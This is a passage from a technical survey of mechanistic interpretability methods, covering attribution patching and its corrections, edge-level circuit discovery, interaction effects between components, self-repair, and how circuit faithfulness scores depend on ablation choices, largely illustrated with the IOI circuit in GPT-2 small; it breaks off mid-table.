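Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Some tests used a single pair of prompts, such as one that calls for Barcelona's country and one that calls for Beijing's. Others used 120 IOI pairs or a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an". The components were either MLP neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used for exact checks.

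Attribution patching needed fewer passes than all the alternatives, which included exact patching in random order, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of components and then searching the strongest blocks. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text, so its success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

Recomputing the softmax removed many false negatives among queries and keys. GradDrop mattered less, recovering only a few neurons on single pairs of prompts. Averaging over many prompts also removes much of the cancellation problem, because different effects cancel on different prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for single pairs, the softmax correction alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

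They judged the methods by ranking and did not report how close the estimates were to the true effects. They also suspect that the tangent works less well for large components such as whole layers.

### Better estimates of single effects

Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between the counterfactual and clean activations:

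(M(a') − M(a)) · (1/10) Σ g′(αM(a) + (1 − α)M(a')), for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

As the number of steps increases, this average approaches the exact effect, because the integral of a slope is the total change. But the number of passes grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the model, because components can share a run only if none of them feeds into another.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) keep the next term of the Taylor expansion instead. If δ is the change in the activation, they add ½δ²g″(M(a)), which takes about one more backward pass. The curvature g″ reflects everything downstream of the component. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between g″ and the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and they argue that earlier fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they correct only local nonlinearity. However, they did not include AtP\*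 in their comparison.

For large changes, they divide δ into several steps and correct each one. The saturated attention example shows why this can be necessary:

| Method | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- |
| Exact patching | 5.00 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 |
| Softmax recomputed | 5.00 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 6.00 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.13 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 4.76 |

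At s = 8 the curve is flat and almost straight, so its curvature there reveals little about the drop further along.

In real models the benefit depends on the task. The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
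| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Integrated gradients with ten steps did about as well as the five-step correction on the two smaller models (3.3 and 17.3), but Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take 25 GPU-days per task on Llama. None of the methods they tried worked well for factual recall, where they corrupted the prompt by replacing one token with a random one.

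*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass by replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It treats some nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers, as constants during the backward pass. RelP needs the same amount of compute as attribution patching, but for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, it raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the agreement circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. But queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, so a method that holds these weights constant assigns no effect to queries and keys and cannot solve the saturation problem.

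Exact measurements of a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample exactly, take the median error and shift the remaining estimates by that amount. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact checks of the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, and corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

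### From components to edges

A circuit also has edges, and there are many more edges than components. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced, applies the same approximation to them. The input to a later component V is a sum that includes the output of each earlier component U. Patching only the edge from U to V therefore changes V's input by U(a') − U(a), and the estimated effect is

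(U(a') − U(a)) · (gradient of Y with respect to V's input)

The same three passes supply all the numbers for every edge.

In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues combined this with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Mueller and colleagues note that the compute required grows only with the number of blends (they use five), whereas interpolating each component's activation, as Marks and colleagues do, also multiplies the compute by the number of layers.

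Sparse autoencoder features have so many edges between them that even gradient methods need a lot of computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces interventions with a sparse linear regression that predicts each component from earlier ones, using activations recorded on many prompts. On small models with known circuits, the method was about as accurate as EAP-IG and much faster. But it loses the main advantage of mediation analysis, because a strong statistical dependence between two components doesn't show that the later one uses the earlier one, or that either affects the output.

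### Turning scores into circuits

The simplest way to get a circuit is to keep everything that scores above a threshold. Marks and colleagues use one threshold for components and another for edges. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave some with no path to the output, so other researchers use a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge connected to the circuit so far.

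Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, improve this step without changing how edges are scored. They resample the prompts to find edges that score consistently, reserve part of the circuit for edges with strong positive scores, and choose edges jointly by integer linear programming instead of greedily. Their circuits were more faithful than those of earlier methods on several benchmark tasks.

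ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time by replacing the activation that passes along it with the counterfactual value. If the model's predictions change by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently and tests the next one in the reduced model. This takes at least one forward pass per edge, and the resulting circuit can depend on the order of the tests.

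ACDC's extra computation can help in cases like the OR model, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Noising either input alone has no effect, so a threshold on individual effects discards both, and the resulting circuit fails. ACDC also removes the first input, but it then tests the second with the first already gone. Removing the second would now change the output, so ACDC keeps it.

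Kramár and colleagues' methods are designed to find the components with the largest single effects, but a circuit made of exactly those components may not be faithful. Interactions such as the OR gate are one reason, but a circuit can also be unfaithful without them. Suppose ten components have effects of 0.2 each, a thousand others have effects of 0.003 each, and the total effect is exactly the sum of these, 5. The ten largest account for only 2 of the 5, so a circuit made of them has a faithfulness of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate single effects don't imply a faithful circuit.

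### How the methods rank

The MIB benchmark gives some evidence on how much this matters. The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results on CMD, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, where lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
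| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

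Exact edge patching measures the effects that the other edge methods estimate, but it produced much worse circuits on Qwen. Because it is so slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, so it can't predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

Whole components score badly partly because the benchmark counts all of each component's outgoing edges against it. Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with blended inputs the best of these methods on average.

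### Learning which components belong together

Newer methods optimise whole circuits instead of adding up single effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give every component a trainable score. At each training step, they draw a circuit size k at random and convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k. Each component outputs a mixture of its own value and its counterfactual value, with its weight setting the proportions, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to improve the model's answer. Because k varies, one training run produces a single ranking from which researchers can take circuits of any size, each nested inside the next.

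In September 2026, the method led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that the logit difference in favor of the right answer is much larger in the circuits than in the full model. This is because Arora and colleagues trained the method's scores to maximize this difference.

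Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, scored the released Matryoshka circuits on CMD, which penalises overshooting. Their totals for 12 combinations of model and task work out to an average CMD of about 0.92, which is worse than the average of about 0.72 for random circuits in Mueller and colleagues' tests. The leaderboard's best method for boosting a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how the model normally produces it, although researchers could train the same method with a loss that rewards matching the model.

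Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, had an average CMD of about 0.24 on the same 12 combinations. It also learns a score for each component, but it looks for the sets of components in the proposed circuit that do the most damage when patched. It starts with large sets, which can reveal components that matter only in combination, and gradually shrinks them. The researchers can also hold later components at their clean values so that they cannot compensate for the damage. In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gives the backup name movers a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). Preventing compensation reverses the order (0.60 against 1.16).

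The next table compares rankings of attention heads on five tasks in three models. Faithfulness is averaged over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits and no credit for values above 1. Necessity is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is patched, averaged in the same way.

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Necessity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 |
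| Exact single-head effects, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Exact single-head effects, absolute value | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Taking absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do when they define a contribution, makes the ranking worse on both measures, because heads that work against the behaviour then rank alongside heads that support it. When the signs are kept, exact single effects do as well as the search over sets, even though they ignore interactions. For attention heads, JuntaLearner's clearest advantage so far is its speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97, but it was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

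## Why do the effects of single components not add up to the effect of a circuit?

A patching experiment on one component measures its effect while the rest of the model is in a particular state. A test of a whole circuit changes many components at once. If a component's effect depends on the state of the others, the single effects can sum to more or less than the joint effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of this difference, first for one component and then for sets.

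### The interaction term

Take the noising effect, then add and subtract the denoising effect:

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] + [Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')]

The first bracket is the denoising effect. The second is the interaction, INT, so

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

For the attention head in the "teacher" example, INT is 3 − 1 − (−1) + (−2) = 1, which is the difference between the noising effect of 4 and the denoising effect of 3. A positive INT means that the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. INT is 1 in the AND model and −1 in the OR model. Vig and colleagues' no-interaction condition is INT = 0.

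The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele had already defined this quantity for medical studies, where he called it "mediated interaction", and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four outcomes. VanderWeele splits a total effect into four parts, two of which require a fixed reference level for the mediator, such as taking no aspirin. Patching with a counterfactual prompt provides no such level, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues use three parts: the denoising effect, the direct effect with the component at its counterfactual value, and INT. In the example, these are 3, 1 and 1.

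### Is one of the two effects "pure"?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and describe the noising effect as a mixture of this pure effect and interaction. Which effect is called pure depends on which prompt serves as the reference, so the label does not imply that noising is a contaminated measurement.

Exchanging a and a' in the formula for INT swaps the first term with the last and the two middle terms with each other, so INT keeps its value. The two effects trade places, however. With the clean prompt as the reference, the pure indirect effect is the noising effect with its sign reversed, and the denoising effect is the one that includes the interaction:

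−(denoising effect) = −(noising effect) + INT

In the example, −3 = −4 + 1. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that "pure" and "total" natural effects differ only in the level at which the investigator holds the exposure, so there is no more reason to call INT an impurity in one effect than to call it a missing part of the other.

### The bypass and the recanting witness

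Interaction is possible because the same information reaches later layers both through a component and around it, via the residual stream. An attention head takes the stream x as input and adds its output h(x) to x, alongside the outputs of the other heads. In the denoised run, later layers receive the clean h(x) with a counterfactual x. In the noised run, they receive a counterfactual h(x) with the clean x.

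This makes x a recanting witness, a term from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005). The paper describes patients who take AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. They would need two values of pneumonia for the same patient: the value under AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics. Pneumonia is called a recanting witness because it can have different values on the two paths, like a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers doesn't cause this problem, because headaches affect survival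 only through painkillers.

Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't settle the antibiotics question by constructing two populations. In both, a treatment lowers the rate of a condition from two thirds to one third. In the first, the treatment changes the result for every patient, since one third have the condition only if treated and two thirds only if untreated. In the second, it changes the result for just one third of patients, while another third always have the condition and the rest never do. Every possible trial would give the same results for both populations, yet the path-specific effects can differ.

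In a neural network, the effect can always be computed, but interpreting it is still difficult. Each patched run combines two halves that don't normally occur together, and they can be combined in two ways. The two ways give different effects if later layers respond nonlinearly to the combination. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their result, and INT is also zero in these models.

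### When is the interaction small?

Let Ψ(z) be the metric as a function of z, the residual stream at the point where component M writes to it. Changing the prompt from a' to a changes M's output by δ_M and the rest of the stream by δ_B. If z' is the stream on the counterfactual prompt, the four runs correspond to four values of z:

- **Counterfactual:** z'
- **Denoised:** z' + δ_M
- **Noised:** z' + δ_B
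- **Clean:** z' + δ_M + δ_B

These are the corners of a parallelogram. The denoising effect is the change in Ψ along one side, and the noising effect is the change along the opposite side. They differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes on the way from one side to the other, and second derivatives measure such changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

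|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

Because the bound contains a product of two distances, interaction shrinks faster than the effects themselves as the two prompts become more similar. Suppose the stream is a single number, the metric is z², and z' = 1:

| δ_M | δ_B | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2² − 1² = 3 | 5² − 4² = 9 | 6 |
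| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1² − 1² = 0.21 | 1.4² − 1.3² = 0.27 | 0.06 |

With the larger changes, the noising effect is three times the denoising effect. When both changes are a tenth as large, INT is a hundredth as large and the two effects are nearly equal.

The prompts need to be similar in their activations rather than their wording for this to apply, because changing one word can change the activations a lot. Interaction can also be small for very different prompts. It is exactly zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if the two contributions to the metric are additive.

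The agreement between the two effects varies widely by task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both effects put the components in the same order. It was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, 0.603 for gender bias, and 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium. Because a rank correlation gives every component equal weight, part of the disagreement may come from differences in the order of components that have almost no effect. The results for individual heads in GPT-2 small, below, are better evidence that interaction changes which heads look important.

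Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, and found almost no interaction between components. Researchers like to test methods on these models because the correct circuit is known. But a method that ranks components by their individual effects could pass every test on compiled models and still fail on trained ones.

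Choosing more similar prompts reduces interaction but can hide parts of the mechanism. For IOI, the counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names remove the information that the duplicate-detecting heads provide. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used counterfactuals that replace tokens symmetrically, INT dropped sharply and the noising and denoising rankings nearly matched. But all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 by noising effect, including one that ranks second with the three-name prompts.

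### Interactions within a set

Let E(S) be the loss when the experimenter patches every component in a set S during a run on the clean prompt. For two components,

E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B)

The last term, the cross-interaction, is the amount by which patching A changes B's effect. It is the same if A and B are swapped.

For three components there are four such terms, one for each pair and one for the trio. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general rule: the joint effect of any set is the sum of the single noising effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset with at least two members. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million of these subsets. Each single noising effect also splits into a denoising effect and an INT, which gives

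joint effect = sum of denoising effects + sum of INTs + sum of cross-interactions

X is an effect in a patched state minus an effect in the clean state. It is positive if A and B are backups for each other (OR), because patching one increases the other's effect. It is negative if B depends on A's output (AND), because patching A reduces B's effect. INT has the opposite signs because it is an effect in the clean state minus one in the counterfactual state.

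Early MLP layers in GPT-2 small are an example of overlap. Michael Hanna and colleagues had studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues mean-ablated the layers labelled MLP1 and MLP2 separately, the metric fell by 0.374 and 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined. This difference is the cross-interaction. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each layer depends on the ones before it. A pure chain would make every cross-interaction negative, but MLP2 has a positive one with both MLP1 and MLP3, so its function partly overlaps with theirs.

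*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds that the effects of single heads in the IOI circuit do not add up when the backups of the name movers are included. Ablating the three name movers together lowers the metric by 0.28, close to the 0.30 predicted from their single effects. But ablating the eleven heads that include the backups lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the predicted 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the single effects come close to adding up.

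*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured synergy and redundancy in the 45 pairs formed by ten IOI heads. The most redundant pair was an induction head and a duplicate-token head. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which both signal that a name has occurred before. The same induction head had the strongest synergy with an S-inhibition head, which uses that signal.

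### Single heads in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The table shows eight heads, with each head's rank among the 144 in parentheses. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
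| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

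The name movers write the answer, so inserting their clean output into the counterfactual run restores much of the preference for "Mary". Removing one of them from the clean run reduces that preference far less, and removing L9H6 even increases it, because the rest of the model compensates.

The induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads have the opposite pattern. They matter in the clean run, where later heads use their signal that "John" is a repeated name, but restoring one of them in the counterfactual run has almost no effect. The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. The counterfactual sentence has entirely different names, so even if a restored signal redirected the name movers' attention, there would be no "Mary" for them to copy.

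The negative name movers hurt performance in both directions, by an amount that depends on other heads. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, the negative name movers' noising effects fall by half.

Summing the published figures for this circuit's 26 heads gives 3.51 for their denoising effects and 2.15 for their INTs, so their noising effects sum to 5.66. Their joint effect is 4.75, so the cross-interactions within the circuit sum to −0.91. This total is small because much larger positive and negative interactions largely cancel. The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate-token or previous-token head all have negative cross-interactions, which sum to −3.49. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover all have positive cross-interactions, which sum to 2.62. A joint effect close to the sum of the single effects is therefore not evidence that the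 components work independently.

### What each ranking misses

Suppose an experimenter who didn't know the circuit kept the 26 heads with the largest effects. Ranking heads by noising effect would select 19 that belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit and miss seven: the name mover L9H6, four backups and both negative name movers. Ranking them by denoising effect would select only 14 that belong, and would miss eight of the nine induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads, as well as L8H6, which has the largest noising effect in the model.

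The two lists together contain 23 of the 26 heads, and the other three are harmful by both measures. This supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions. However, the combined list has at least 35 heads, so at least 12 of them are not in the circuit.

The published circuit is an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with a 2% threshold that they called arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave much like name movers. It also isn't clear how much the missing heads matter for faithfulness. In the JuntaLearner experiments, circuits built from exact, signed single effects were about as faithful as circuits found by searching over sets of components. Ranking components by their single effects can therefore be enough to build a faithful circuit, even when the ranking misidentifies the mechanism.

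### What interaction does to the faithfulness score

The circuit and its complement are two sets of heads, so the rule for two components applies to them. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, the losses were 4.75 for the circuit, 1.44 for the complement and 3.68 for all 144 heads. The cross-interaction is

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.52

(The exact sum is −2.51. The total differs here because the three inputs are rounded.) On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, patching every head did less damage than patching the circuit alone.

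Each set's effect depends on the state of the other:

| Patched set | Other set intact | Other set already patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit | 4.75 | 2.24 |
| Complement | 1.44 | −1.08 |

The components outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is not, so neither part accounts for a fixed share of the behaviour.

The circuit's share of the total effect depends on whether the complement is patched. The faithfulness score of about 0.61 is 2.24/3.68, the circuit's effect with the complement already patched divided by the effect of all heads. With the complement intact, the circuit's share is 4.75/3.68, or 129%. Both percentages are correct, so the score doesn't mean that the circuit contributes 61% of the effect and the other heads contribute 39%.

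The complement's own score, the completeness score, was about −0.29. In general, the two scores are related by

faithfulness of the circuit + faithfulness of the complement = 1 + X/E(all)

where X is the cross-interaction between the two sets. Here the sum is about 0.32. Without any interaction it would be 1, and a completeness score would reveal nothing that the faithfulness score hadn't already. Researchers need both scores because models do have interactions, and the distance of the sum from 1 shows how large the interaction is.

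### Self-repair

A negative INT like L9H9's suggests that later parts of the model compensate when an earlier part fails, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first was the layer's direct effect, its own contribution to the logit of the predicted word with all later layers held at their original outputs. The second was the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output and let the later layers respond. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers would be missing an input, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

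Two responses accounted for the difference. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted word, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

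McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. In the erasure version, f = −x always cancels x. In the self-repair version, f is 0 if x equals u, and otherwise f supplies the missing u. Let u be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and patch x:

| Version | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Counterfactual | INT |
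| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-repair gives the same four outputs as the OR model, so denoising detects x. With erasure, neither noising nor denoising detects x and the interaction term (INT) is zero, so an INT of zero doesn't rule out compensation.

A negative INT doesn't prove that a backup mechanism exists. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary training text. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They estimate that perhaps 30% of it comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its norm. Removing a head usually reduces the norm, so the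 step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains.

If S and S' are the factors before and after ablation, the logit changes by

(S/S' − 1) · (original logit) + (S/S') · (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S' is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

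The IOI heads also show that INT is a poor guide to which heads back up others. Four backup heads resemble name movers and have a negative INT, yet three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found clearer responses in other heads when they ablated the three name movers. The noising effect of L10H2, a backup head with an INT near zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). The negative name mover L10H7 changed even more, from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the compensation thus comes from a head that stops suppressing the right answer, which resembles the weakened erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLPs.

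Newer models may have more of this kind of cancellation than GPT-2. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2. This happens on nearly all tokens in ordinary runs, without any ablation. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Like erasure in the toy model, a proportional correction would shrink noising and denoising effects alike without producing much interaction, so comparing the two effects would not reveal it.

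### Causes that a single test cannot find

Philosophers encountered these problems long before researchers began patching transformers. Under the counterfactual theory of causation, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory along with its known weaknesses.

One weakness of the simple test is that it misses causes when an effect is overdetermined. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. By the simple test neither rock is a cause, because the bottle would still have broken if only one had been thrown. Two neurons can be in the same position if each is enough to push a later neuron close to its maximum. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken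 it otherwise. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, because they take over only if the main heads fail.

Mueller expects ablation to find the preempting cause and miss the backup. Ablation does even worse in the IOI results, where the name mover L9H6 ranks only 142nd by noising effect because of self-repair.

His proposed remedy is to test in both directions, by ablating a component when it is active and by activating it when it is not. This works for any number of rocks, because a single rock is enough to break an otherwise untouched bottle. But it fails if each sufficient cause has two parts. Consider

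output = (A₁ AND A₂) OR (A₃ AND A₄)

with every input 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Noising A₁ changes nothing, because A₃ and A₄ keep the output at 1. Denoising A₁ changes nothing, because A₂ is still 0. INT is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The same is true of the other three inputs, so all the single-component scores are zero while the total effect is 1. Only an experiment on a pair, such as noising A₁ and A₃ together, reveals anything.

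How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add together, so each component can still be detected. MLP1 and MLP2 overlap only partially in this way. Each has a sizeable effect alone, and the sum of their separate effects is only about a fifth smaller than their joint effect.

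Effects can also disappear along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes him to duck, and ducking saves his life. But he would have survived without the boulder too, so his survival doesn't depend on it. Similarly, component A in a model may strongly affect component B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output.

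Mueller found a gap in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that explained how the model computes it. When he used that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output, he found earlier features for specific numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A search based on the output had missed these features, even though they help explain how the model works. Keeping every such local dependency would make circuits too large to read, so he recommends keeping only some.

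### Should researchers try to remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against reporting only denoising effects, which would hide the heads that detect the repeated name, and against using more similar prompts, which would hide some of the same heads. They propose treating INT as a diagnostic instead. A large value indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt and that a ranking by single effects may miss part of the mechanism.

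Their view has a precedent in medicine. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, compare simplified versions of two diseases in which an exposure acts through the damage it causes. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because otherwise the tissue heals. This effect is entirely interaction. Heavy radiation damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure has ended, so this effect is entirely pure mediation. A doctor can use this distinction to judge whether removing the exposure would still help, but an analyst who treated interaction as a nuisance would lose it.

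INT is useful as a warning, and anyone who has already measured noising effects needs only one more patched run per component for each pair of prompts to compute it. In the IOI circuit, it correctly flags the name movers and the duplicate-detecting heads, which are the heads badly misplaced in one ranking or the other.

The case for inferring a component's role from its INT is weaker. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The grouping by role looked convincing partly because Wang and colleagues had already identified the roles by ablating groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that other models may not divide into such distinct groups. The effects also vary widely around their averages. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising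 effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

To learn which components interact, researchers have to patch them at the same time. Testing all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but testing only pairs would miss mechanisms that involve three or more heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest first grouping components by function and then testing the groups, as Wang and colleagues did by hand.

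## How much does a faithfulness score depend on the ablation, the metric and the prompts?

Wang and colleagues found that the 26 heads in the IOI circuit recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the same heads at about 61%. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the replacements from individual prompts, so the two percentages measure different quantities and do not conflict. Such changes to the intervention can greatly affect the score when components interact, as they do in this circuit.

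A score can also be inaccurate because of the limited number of prompts. Testing more prompts reduces this sampling error but would not remove the difference between 87% and 61%.

### Other ways to score the IOI circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
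- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to insert in place of the original activations
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove clean activations or restore them
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement

One paper compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. It then rescored the IOI circuit in several ways, some of which gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

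| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI score |
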